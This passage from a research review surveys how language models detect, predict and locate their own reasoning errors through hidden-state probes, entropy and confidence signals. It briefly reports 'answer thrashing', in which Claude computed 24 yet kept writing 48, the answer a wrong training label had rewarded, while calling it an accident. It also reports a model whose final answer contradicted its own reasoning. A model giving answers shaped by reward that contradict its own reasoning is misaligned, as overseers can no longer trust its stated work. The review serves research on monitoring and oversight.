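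Average token entropy spiked in the segment where the failure began, and invalid segments had higher entropy than valid ones overall. Because the segment's average covers tokens before and after the mistake, some of the spike could be a reaction to a wrong number already in the text. The spike therefore doesn't show that the model became uncertain before it made the error.

Their method for preventing failures, GUARD, uses a more precisely timed signal, the entropy just before the first token of each new segment. If this entropy is unusually high for that solution, GUARD generates three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. This choice could favour a confident error.

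Over 85% of failure onsets fell within the first 30% of the solution. They would fall later, as a percentage, if the solutions had stopped sooner, because failed solutions had many more segments than successful ones and most of the extra length came after the onset.

The researchers also sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before each failure. In more than 20% of failed solutions, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so the failure was not yet certain at that point.

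### Two sums in one hidden state

In arithmetic, the state before the token can reveal both the digit the model is about to write and the correct one. Sun and colleagues read both digits from Gemma 2 2B at "=" and built an error detector that predicts a mistake when the two readings disagree.

One version relies on the way the model's later layers arrange the digits, roughly in a circle. The probe projects the hidden state onto a plane, finds its angle θ, and converts the angle to a digit:

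digit = 10θ / 2π

If the probe for the correct sum gives an angle of 144 degrees, which stands for 4, and the probe for the model's output gives 108 degrees, which stands for 3, the detector predicts an error before the model has written anything. Most of the detectors exceeded 90% accuracy on a test set in which half the answers were wrong. Detectors in the early layers, where the correct sum is not yet readable, did little better than chance.

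Detectors trained on bare sums were also about 85% accurate on GSM8K word problems that needed only addition, where the model wrote each step as an equation. Of 685 steps, the best detector flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 right ones. When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 11.8% of the wrong ones, or about 21. With most versions of the request, it left all the right ones intact.

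The detector read the state before the digit, but the request to try again came after the model had written the number, so this experiment did not use the early warning to prevent the error. The low number of false alarms depends on the test set, in which roughly half the steps were wrong. In ordinary use, where errors are rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

### After the answer token

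Earlier work often placed its probes at the end of the question or response. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues showed that this misses much of the signal. They looked for the exact answer tokens, the ones that would alter whether the response is correct if they were changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

| Where the probe reads Mistral 7B | AUROC on trivia | AUROC on maths |
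|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The best results came from a state computed after the model had processed the complete answer. Results were worse at the first answer token and at the token just before the answer, but about as good at the token just after it. This gain is much larger than the 0.005 that Yeom and colleagues found, but they added only one token. Orgad and colleagues let the models answer freely, so a probe at the end of the question had to work before an answer that might come many words later.

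They also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. Accuracy improved on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions. The gains were largest where the model had no consistent preference for the right answer. Because the probe was choosing between answers to the same question, the state after an answer must contain information about that particular answer. Early forecasts have mostly failed to show such information.

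The signal depends on the kind of task. A probe trained on one task rarely did better than the model's output scores when tested on another that needed different skills. Among probes for identifying the type of error, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. Again, a stable wrong belief seems harder to read from the hidden states than wavering.

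### Answer thrashing

Sometimes a model works out the right answer, writes a wrong one, notes the mistake and then repeats it. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing. In one training transcript, Claude calculated that a triangle's area was 24 but wrote 48. It commented "I keep writing 48 by accident", restated 24 and wrote 48 again. After several more rounds, it gave 48 as its final answer.

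The training data contained a wrong label for this problem, so Claude had earned more reward for answering 48. Anthropic's researchers traced the output back to a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. The source of this error was visible long before the wrong token, whereas in the looped-model study the early states gave little sign of the wrong answer. But this is a single transcript, and the researchers knew which answer to trace.

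Thrashing looks more like a conflict between a memorised answer, 48, and a fresh calculation, which gives 24, than like either of the two kinds of error described earlier. A sampling slip should not keep recurring, and a wrong belief does not explain why the model keeps deriving 24. Each time the model has to write the number, it writes the memorised answer. Once 48 is in the text, the model can compare it with the calculation in later states.

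This also complicates the earlier experiment with the word "bread", in which models accepted an inserted word if their previous activity had represented it. Claude called 48 an accident even though a feature for writing 48 had been active from the start. The written calculation may have outweighed that feature when the model judged its own output.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. Thrashing also occurred with variable names in code, so a wrong label is not always the cause. The card suggests memorised sequences as a broader explanation. The model usually recovered, but occasionally it returned an empty answer.

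The researchers averaged the model's internal representations of emotions over 40 episodes. Representations of concepts such as "stubborn" and "outraged" spiked when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when the model recovered. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports that such representations track which emotion concept applies at a given point in the text. They do not have to involve any feeling. The spike suggests that the model registers the error almost immediately. It would be a warning if it began in the state before the wrong token, but it seems more likely to be a reaction that began in the state after, because only that state has the wrong answer as input.

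A model can also write an answer that contradicts its reasoning without showing signs of noticing. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested this by challenging models' answers over eight rounds. In one example, after being asked "Are you sure?", the model again concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but then answered D. A monitor could catch this error from the text alone, by comparing the answer with the reasoning before it.

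## After the error: how a model evaluates an answer it has just written

Once a model has written a complete answer, every later hidden state can draw on both the question and the answer. These states might only encode how probable the answer was when the model wrote it, or they might also contain a new evaluation of whether the answer fits the question. Such an evaluation could expose an error even when the model had assigned the wrong answer a high probability.

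### First-order and second-order confidence

Researchers who study human decisions draw the same distinction. In a first-order account, a person's confidence comes from the same evidence that produced the choice. In a second-order account, it comes from a partly separate signal. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, modelled both with a simple task in which a person says whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The person's evidence is a noisy number, X_act. If it is positive the person answers "right", and otherwise "left". Confidence is then

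z = P(the choice is correct | X_conf, the choice)

where X_conf is the evidence available when the person judges the choice.

In the first-order model, the evidence behind a person's confidence (X_conf) is the same as the evidence behind their answer (X_act). Suppose X_act averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with a standard deviation of 1. The stimulus moves right, but noise makes X_act −0.3, so the person answers "left" with a confidence of 0.65. Confidence can never fall below 0.5, because evidence that favoured "right" would have made the person answer "right", so a first-order decider can be unsure of an answer but can never conclude that it was wrong.

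If a second, equally noisy sample of 1.2 arrives after the choice, the two samples together favour "right" and confidence in "left" drops to 0.14. In the general second-order model, X_act and X_conf are two signals with correlation ρ. The less noise in X_conf, the more errors the model can detect. If the two signals are equally noisy and ρ reaches 1, they are identical and error detection becomes impossible.

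For a language model, the first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens, which under greedy decoding gives no reason to doubt the chosen token. The argument doesn't fully extend to whole answers, because an answer can have the most probable first token and still be less probable in total than another answer, as with "Mos" and Saint Basil's Cathedral. A model could in principle catch such an error by adding up its original probabilities, without any second signal.

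### How people catch their own errors

The human evidence goes back to Rabbitt (1966), who timed people as they made rapid choices among four or ten responses. They corrected their errors 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent correct responses. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews later work showing that people reliably catch such errors without feedback, but less well when the stimulus was very brief. This suggests that they keep processing the stimulus after they respond. Rabbitt compared this to a committee that decides before all the votes are in and learns of its mistake from the late ones.

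Correcting an error and noticing it are partly separate. People can begin a correction within 10 to 20 milliseconds of an error, even when the experimenter has told them not to correct themselves, but they take longer to report the error. In one kind of eye-movement task, people corrected all their errors but noticed only half of them. An electrical signal that appears in the brain within 100 milliseconds of an error was equally strong whether or not they noticed it. A later signal appeared reliably only when they noticed the error. Language models show a similar gap when their later computation takes account of an error that they never mention in the text.

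The second-order model also predicts that people judge their accuracy better after responding than before, because their response is evidence about what they perceived. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* confirmed this in two experiments, in which confidence ratings tracked accuracy more closely once information about the response was available.

After a language model writes an answer, it runs through all its layers again at each later position, with the finished answer as part of its input. It receives no new outside evidence. A model could reject an answer without being able to produce a better one, much as a person can recognise that a name is wrong without recalling the right one.

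### Confidence stored at the line break

When a model states its confidence, it might compute the rating on request or retrieve one it has already computed. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*. They gave the model a trivia question and its own short answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence levels. The model's internal state at the line break cannot depend on the request, which comes after it.

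The researchers found the direction in which the hidden states of high- and low-confidence answers differ, and shifted the state at one position along it. Doing this at the last answer token or at the line break raised or lowered the confidence that the model later stated. It had no effect at the first answer token or at the position just before it, whose state produces that token.

They also transplanted line-break states between questions. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. A state from another high-confidence answer did not lower it. So the line-break state carries information about confidence, not just the content of the answer.

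To trace where the rating comes from, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism by which one position takes information from earlier ones. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the final position to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking its direct attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to the hundred or more tokens between the line break and the final position.

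The stored signal is mostly not a copy of the answer's probability. Six measures based on log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the model's state at the line break explained 38%. In another analysis in the paper, the line break explained about 75% and the position before the answer about 20%. The exact share is uncertain, but the line break explained far more in both analyses.

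Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly less well (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer did (0.75), so a separate signal is not necessarily more accurate. Stated confidence could still be useful if it fails on different answers than log-probability does.

### Which errors the model rejects

In the later study, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma check its own trivia answers to test whether this signal also supports error detection. Gemma rated its confidence when it first answered, and it saw its own verdict on that answer before giving a second one.

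Gemma rejected about 540 of its 1,764 wrong answers and about 110 of its 5,459 right ones. Roughly five in six rejections were therefore correct, but Gemma did not reject more than 1,200 of its wrong answers.

The researchers trained probes on the model's state at the line break before the instruction to verify. The AUROCs in the study measure different things on different sets of answers.

| What the score predicts | Answers included | Log-probability | Stated confidence | Line-break probe |
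|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict | all 7,223 | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.986 |
| The model's verdict | 1,764 wrong answers | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes its answer | 1,764 wrong answers | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.921 |
| Whether the new answer is right | 856 wrong answers that it changed | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.614 |

The figure of 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts the model's evaluation of its answer, not how accurately the probe identifies wrong answers. These differ because the model answers "yes" for most of its errors.

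The second row is the best evidence for a second-order signal. All the answers in it are wrong, so the task is to distinguish the errors that the model will reject from those it will endorse. Log-probability performs at about chance, with a score of 0.481 in the paper's main text and 0.530 in an appendix. The probe scores 0.958, though the paper gives 0.892 beside a plot of the probe's scores on wrong answers. Both figures are far above chance. The probe can thus largely predict whether the model will reject an error before the model is asked to evaluate it. The model's evaluation has almost nothing to do with how probable the answer was when the model wrote it.

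The signal also helps predict which answers the model will change when its verdict does not. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. The probe predicted which of the endorsed errors Gemma would change, with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for a baseline built from the model's outputs.

### Can the model tell which errors it can fix?

When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether Gemma had rejected the first answer or endorsed it. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. The probe predicted this slightly better, at 0.614, and the paper concludes that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error.

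The result is weak support for this conclusion. A control classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer was right, which the paper calls near chance. The two scores may not cover the same answers, but the comparison leaves little for a special signal of correctability to explain.

Question difficulty is another possible explanation. The researchers controlled for it by sampling 20 new answers to each question and counting how many were right, and the probe still improved the prediction. But the baseline in that test already scored 0.915, so the test must have included many easy cases beyond the 856 changed errors.

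Replications gave higher scores, with the probe reaching 0.679 on 741 changed errors from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, and 0.862 on a task where Gemma had to label how two statements relate. On the labeling task, though, a model that drops one of three labels has only two left to choose from. A correctability probe trained on either task scored close to chance on the other, at 0.547 and 0.477. So if models do register that an error is fixable, they seem to do so differently for each kind of task.

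The first prompt forbade reasoning, but the second answers often included some. Part of the second attempt's gain in accuracy could therefore come from the reasoning rather than from the stored evaluation.

### From the answer to the verdict

The researchers also used their experiment with corrupted answers to trace how the evaluation reaches the verdict. For 1,000 of the questions, they replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, then restored the original state at one position and layer at a time.

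Restoring the last answer token worked best at layer 15 of 62 and recovered all of the lost ability. Restoring the line break worked best at layer 30 and recovered part of it. Restoring the final token of the prompt worked best at layer 35 and again recovered all of it. This order suggests that the evaluation starts while the model processes the end of the answer, develops at the line break and then reaches the position that produces the verdict.

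The results were different when the researchers removed information by replacing a token's state with an average. Replacing only the line break's state did not reduce error detection at any layer, while replacing only the last answer token's state eliminated it in the early and middle layers. At layer 27, sensitivity fell from about 1.2 to 0.82 with only the answer token replaced, and to 0.31 with both replaced. The line break can therefore carry the evaluation, but it isn't essential because the last answer token holds much of the same information. That token also represents the answer itself, so replacing its state may remove the answer as well as the model's evaluation of it.

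Qwen showed the same pattern, but replacing the answer in its prompt lowered its sensitivity only from 1.44 to 0.83. More than half of its apparent ability to detect errors remained without the answer, probably because the model can judge from the question alone how likely it is to fail. Part of what looks like an evaluation of the answer is therefore a response to the question's difficulty, which is also the main influence on forecasts made before the error.

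### When checking means matching digits

A check can be separate from the process that produced an answer and still have little to do with whether the answer is true. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked four small models whether solutions to short word problems were valid. Each solution had a worked sum and a final statement, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Most models did well when only the sum's result or only the final number was wrong, with average accuracies from about 60% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 99% for its maths-trained version.

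The researchers then put the same wrong number in both places, so that the text read "5 + 8 = 16" and Jane had 16 apples. Accuracy fell to between 3% and 41%, and the maths-trained model did worst. Yet all four models gave the right result every time they had to complete the sum themselves.

The failure comes from what the paper calls consistency heads. An attention head is a component that reads information from earlier positions, and consistency heads respond to whether the digits in the sum and in the final answer match. The researchers took the activity of six such heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B from a problem with mismatched numbers and inserted it while the model processed a problem whose numbers matched but were wrong. The model then detected far more of the errors. Six randomly chosen heads were the control.

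Such a surface comparison can find a copying mistake. In Fleming and Daw's terms, it is a second signal separate from X_act, but it contains no information about the true answer when both numbers are wrong in the same way. A useful evaluation must be partly independent of the original choice and contain information about the true answer.

Gemma seems to use more than surface features when it checks trivia answers. A classifier based on words and lengths predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of only 0.564. Gemma also judged wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 questions. It accepted 2% of answers from an unrelated subject, 11% of clearly wrong answers on the right topic and 31% of plausible ones. A check based only on whether the answer was the right type of thing would have accepted most of the plausible ones.

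On the same set of questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. This is weak evidence that it accepts its own errors more readily than supplied ones, because the two sets of errors came from different questions. Its own errors came only from questions it got wrong, while the supplied errors covered every question, including the many it could answer. A wrong answer is much easier to reject when the model can produce the right one.

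The trivia and arithmetic results are compatible. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied inserted errors in arithmetic, using models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, while Kumaran and colleagues studied natural errors on trivia questions, using models of 7 and 27 billion. Either the task or the model size could explain the difference in results. Testing a large model on sums it got wrong itself would help separate the two explanations.

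### A model that has been asked to check

In the trivia study, Gemma judged its answers when asked and did not stop to correct itself partway through one. The state at the line break came before the request for a verdict, so the request did not create it. But that state came from a separate run, because the original run used a different prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence rating together. The experiment shows that an evaluation forms once the model has read a finished answer and that the model can use it when asked, but not that the model would have acted on it unprompted.

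Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use this signal to decide when to backtrack, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from their earlier paper on confidence, which included Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its stated confidence also depended on the line break after the final answer, but averaging out the model's state at that position had little effect because its written reasoning carried the same information at many other positions.

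Other evidence suggests that models make poor use of their confidence when nobody asks them to act on it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) collected models' confidence ratings before and after they solved a problem. Accuracy generally rose with both ratings, but low confidence did not consistently lead to longer reasoning in any model. Anthropic's models often reasoned less on problems they were confident about, while several open-weight models reasoned more on them.

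## Detecting, predicting and locating an error are different achievements

A signal can show that a solution contains an error without showing whether the final answer will be wrong or which step went wrong first. A probe can do one of these tasks almost perfectly and another no better than chance.

### Errors planted in the text

Goel and colleagues' experiment with corrupted arithmetic shows the sharpest contrast. They generated 500 problems of two to four steps from templates and made 1,400 written step-by-step solutions, or traces, from them. In 900 of these, a program replaced one step's answer with a wrong one and recalculated the later steps from it. Some wrong answers were one too high or ten times too large. Others came from using the wrong operation, unit or percentage, such as 70% instead of 30%.

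Every corrupted trace has a clean counterpart with the same question, so a probe cannot score well just by recognising hard questions. In models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, probes detected errors with an AUROC above 0.98, and above 0.91 when the test errors were of a kind missing from the training data.

The researchers then used the same probe's score to predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. They counted a failure when the model answered wrongly with the planted error but correctly without it. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance level.

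The hidden states may still contain information about the outcome. The researchers had trained the probe to detect corruption, and it flagged nearly all corrupted traces, which left little variation for separating harmful errors from harmless ones. A probe trained to predict the outcome might do better. The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so most of the traces that did not count as failures probably came from problems the model would have got wrong even without the corruption.

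Goel and colleagues also tried three responses to the probe's alarm. On 65 corrupted traces, Qwen2.5-3B gave these results:

| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several next steps and keep the one with the lowest error score | 4 | 1 |

Regenerating the step gave a net gain of five answers, which could easily be chance. It worked best on wrong units, where it rescued seven answers and broke one, and did harm on wrong percentages, where it rescued two and broke four. It also cut the share of traces that set off the probe from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve to match, so the planted error was often not the only obstacle to a right answer. Sampling several next steps was safer, and on Llama-3.1-8B it rescued four answers and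 broke none. But it leaves the earlier wrong number in the text, which limits how much it can repair.

In all these traces, the model was reading a mistake it had not made. Results on models' own errors are less impressive. For example, the arithmetic detectors of Sun and colleagues were 80% to 90% accurate on the steps of word problems. Planted errors may be a poor substitute for a model's own errors in training too. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on solutions, a fifth of which contained one to four inserted errors. The models learned to predict the steps that recognise and correct each inserted error, but the training did not make them correct their own.

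### When a solution stops being recoverable

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that models make themselves. The researchers had two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, attempt 35,854 hard maths problems, usually four times each. They cut each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. A prefix is the problem plus all the steps up to some point, and it is recoverable if the model can still reach a correct answer from there.

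They estimated this with rollouts, usually 8 or 16 from each tested prefix. The value of the prefix that ends at step t is the chance that a rollout from it succeeds:

V_t = P(correct answer | prefix up to step t)

A low value at one step does not mean that the attempt is lost, because the model may later find a better approach. The researchers therefore used the best reachable value, the highest value at this step or any later step of the same trace:

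V\*_t = max V_t′, over all t′ ≥ t

This number never rises as the trace goes on. If it is at or below 0.1 before the model has written anything, the failure is a capability gap. If it stays above 0.1 to the end, the failure is a near miss, because the model could still have succeeded from its last prefix. In the remaining failures, it drops to 0.1 or below partway through, at the fatal step, which the paper calls the PIT step.

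Suppose a model chooses a sound approach, makes a sign error in step 6 and then works out the consequences. The researchers run eight rollouts from each tested step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts out of 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

All the rollouts from step 2 failed, but the trace later reached a point from which three of eight succeeded, so step 2 was not fatal. The best reachable value first falls below 0.1 at step 6. Since the researchers tested only every second step after the first few, they would have seen the same numbers if the sign error were in step 5. If two rollouts from step 8 had succeeded, the failure would have been a near miss.

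For the 8B model, 53% of the incorrect traces were capability gaps, about 38% had a fatal step and about 9% were near misses. A near miss may need only another try, but after a fatal step the model needs to return to an earlier point. More attempts by the same model are unlikely to help with a capability gap.

These categories depend on the procedure. The original attempts could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout stopped at 4,096, so some apparent capability gaps may be problems that need longer reasoning. "Fatal" can also be too strong, because the best reachable value was usually already low just before the fatal step. In many traces, that step removed only a small remaining chance of success.

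### Which failures a probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether its final answer was right. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's advantage was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had required in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the classifier, so the score contains some information that those features lack.

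The researchers then counted an incorrect trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. For the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of the traces with a fatal step, 80% of the capability gaps and 47% of the near misses. These rates are high partly because of the cutoff. About 83% of all 8B traces were correct, so a well-calibrated probe will score most traces above 50%.

The cutoff does not explain why the probe scores the two types differently. It gave a random trace with a fatal step a higher score than a random near miss 76% of the time, so it tended to assign more confidence to the attempts that were beyond recovery. Trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success did not account for the difference in miss rates. One possible reason is that the model's answer is still unsettled at the end of a near miss, but settled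 and wrong after a fatal step. That would fit with confident wrong beliefs being hard to detect.

Another probe used the same layers but was trained on the rollout success rates of incorrect traces. It reversed the order, scoring the trace with a fatal step higher only 40% of the time. The hidden states therefore contain information that supports either ranking, and a probe's confidence depends heavily on its training. The two probes also differed in attention mask, step weighting and training schedule, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal.

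The study had modest success in distinguishing traces with a fatal step from traces that reflect a capability gap. A classifier that used a sparse, much wider description of the model's activity scored 0.72 at 8B, against 0.67 for the best baseline that didn't use internal activity. The classifier works only on a finished trace that is already known to be wrong.

Whether an error is recoverable also depends on the available remedy. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) compared retries with interventions that change the token probabilities, such as blending in the predictions of the model's version before post-training. A retry draws from the same probabilities, so a wrong token with a high probability remains the most likely choice, whereas blending can make another token more likely. Of 1,423 problems on which small models had failed at least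 once, retrying was enough for 43%, an intervention did clearly better for 37%, and nothing worked for 20%.

Statistics of the token probabilities in the failed attempts helped sort these problems into groups. Retrying rescued 40% of the problems in one group and 65% in another. Choosing a remedy by group rescued 891 problems, only slightly more than the 860 rescued by retrying. The statistics could not predict which remedy would work best for an individual problem.

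### Finding the step

A fatal step tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that looks only at length:

predicted step = round(f · (L − 1))

Here L is the number of steps, and the researchers fitted the fraction f on other problems. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in a 21-step trace, which counts as a hit if the fatal step is between 13 and 17.

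At 4B, the rule identified 46.9% of the fatal steps. A probe trained to locate the fatal step identified 46.3% on average and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. At 8B, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates the value of each step. It identified 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

The hidden states may still contain the error's location. Averaging five of the pointing probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings, so they used some information besides length. A processing mistake also made the probes read hidden states from slightly too early in the text. For about half the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are noisy because each is based on a small number of rollouts. The result is strong evidence against these probes but much weaker evidence against locating errors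 from hidden states in general.

A method can detect errors well but locate them poorly, even on data where the first error is labelled. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) tested several detectors on ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which annotators marked the first wrong step.

| Detector | AUROC for wrong steps | Accuracy at finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
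| Token entropy | 0.57 | 46.3% |
| Attention patterns | 0.62 | 43.8% |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.68 | 24.4% |
| Network trained on sequences of hidden states | 0.75 | 34.4% |

The two best detectors were the two worst at locating the first error. In this test every step after the first error counts as wrong, so a detector can get a high AUROC by recognising the later steps. Localisation depends on the first alarm, so it fails if there is a false alarm before the error. If ten correct steps come first and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the detector reaches the error without one only about 60% of the time. The entropy method's accuracy may overstate how well it locates errors, though. If that figure includes solutions with no error, a detector that rarely raises an alarm gets credit for them.

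The network in the last row also failed to transfer to other language models. Its AUROC was about 0.94 across the study's data on the model it was trained for, but between 0.33 and 0.59 on others.

### Why the present may not settle the question

Even a perfect reader of the text so far may be unable to tell whether the model can no longer recover. Suppose that after some step the model has a 0.1 chance of finding a key idea. If it finds the idea, its chance of a right answer rises to 0.8, and otherwise it falls to zero. Its current chance of a right answer is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1.

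Two attempts can share this prefix and both end in a wrong answer. In the first, the model finds the idea but later makes a careless mistake, so the best reachable value at the shared prefix is 0.8 and recovery was still possible. In the second, the model never finds the idea, so the best reachable value is 0.08 and recovery was already lost. The prefix and its hidden states are identical in both attempts, so no probe can classify both correctly.

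Subhnil and colleagues prove the general version. A function of the prefix can recover the best reachable value exactly only if

Var(V\*_t | prefix) = 0

which means that every way the failed attempt might continue leads to the same best value. They did not measure how often this condition fails. It also cannot explain why their pointing probe did badly, because that probe read finished traces. Once a trace is complete and the value of each prefix is known, the fatal step is simply the one after the last value above 0.1.

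The limit applies to a monitor that reads a solution as the model writes it. It can estimate the chance that the model can no longer recover, but sometimes it cannot determine this with certainty. The same is true of first-step forecasts like that of Yuan and colleagues, and of points of no return in an agent's run.

Rollouts can locate the fatal step afterwards, but they take extra computation. A search that tested about seven prefixes per trace came within two steps of the fatal step in 80% of cases. The search used the same rollouts that had defined the fatal step, so the 80% figure is evidence that the search saves computation, not that the labels are accurate.

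### Where an error starts and where it shows

The fatal step may not be the first mistake. Most of the failures that Zhu and colleagues studied began early in the solution, whereas half of the fatal steps in Qwen3's traces came more than 70% of the way through. These results come from different models and problems, but some gap is to be expected, since a model can make a mistake early and remain able to correct it for many steps. If that is common, an alarm that comes after the first mistake can still come in time for the model to correct it.

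The error may become visible at yet another step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace about a boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 asserts a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 discuss genes and immune cells plausibly, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. A checker that went through the trace in order identified step 5 as the error, but the annotated origin was step 2. The error in step 5 looks more like a separate mistake than a consequence of step 2, but the example still shows how an obvious error can distract from an earlier one.

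A forward checker tests whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Wang and colleagues added a second test, which checks whether the next step can properly build on the current one. When a step passes the first test but fails the second, their method examines it more closely, then rewrites several candidate steps one at a time and checks whether each rewrite removes the inconsistency. The whole method works by prompting a language model and doesn't use hidden states.

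On medical traces with inserted errors, the new method found the first error in 27% to 42% of cases, depending on which model did the checking, compared with 12% to 34% for the forward checker. Part of the gain came from flagging errors more readily, as the new method also wrongly flagged 2 to 11 percentage points more of the correct traces. On school maths, it improved error finding by at most six points. In a structured arithmetic task, the forward checker was slightly better on the shortest problems, and the new method led by ten points on the longest. This pattern would be expected if errors in longer chains become apparent further from where they occur.

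A solution can be wrong even when every equation in it is true. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026), this was the case for 67% of the wrong solutions that Llama 2 7B, a weak model by current standards, gave to school maths problems. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. To work out the owner's daily income, the model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. The arithmetic is right, but there is no reason to multiply 16 by 3, and the correct answer is $18.

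Hegde's detector checked for false equations, unused numbers and similar signs, and it passed this solution. It flagged only 12% of failures with a wrong plan but correct arithmetic, compared with 18% of correct solutions. To find such failures, Hegde changed a number in the question and compared the model's new answer with the one its written method would give. With eggs at $5, the method gives $205, but the model answered $450. This test caught 81% of the failures caused by a wrong plan or a misread question, but it also rejected 45% of the correct solutions.

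A flag is useful only if the retry that follows does more good than harm. Suppose a share π of the flagged answers is wrong, and a retry repairs wrong answers at a rate R and damages right ones at a rate D. Retrying helps on balance when πR is greater than (1 − π)D, which gives

π > D / (R + D)

Hegde found that retrying corrected 12.3% of wrong answers. If retrying also made 30% of right answers wrong, at least 71% of the flagged answers would have to be wrong for retries to break even. Hegde estimated that even a perfect detector, with the same number of retries, would correct the answers to only 66 of 1,319 questions.

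### Models that look for their own first mistake

A model can also search its own written reasoning for the first error. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that the best models of the time struggled to locate even clear logical mistakes. The models did improve their answers on five tasks when told where the mistake was.

Newer models do better, at least when the reasoning steps are numbered. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote its reasoning one step at a time. When the answer was wrong, the researchers told the model so and asked it to name the first faulty step. They then deleted that step and everything after it, and let the model continue.

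The text that remained was free of errors in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, and larger models generally did better. When the researchers presented the same reasoning as continuous text and asked the model to quote the faulty passage, the range was 17% to 67%. Since the reasoning was identical, the numbered steps must have improved the results by making the error easier to point to.

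The researchers had no true record of the first error, so they used the consensus of three Claude models, which agreed unanimously in 68% of cases. A model also got credit for cutting the text too early, because the remaining steps were still error-free. Still, the larger models often named the exact step the Claude models had chosen, rather than simply restarting.

Models were 2.7 times as likely to produce a right answer when they continued from error-free text as when they continued from text that still contained the error. Some of that difference may arise because a model is more likely to find its mistake in a problem it can solve. When the models also had to judge whether an answer was wrong, the procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. Their judgement became less reliable with each round, and they increasingly failed to recognise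 the correct answers still under review.

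## Backtracking: what happens before a model writes "Wait"

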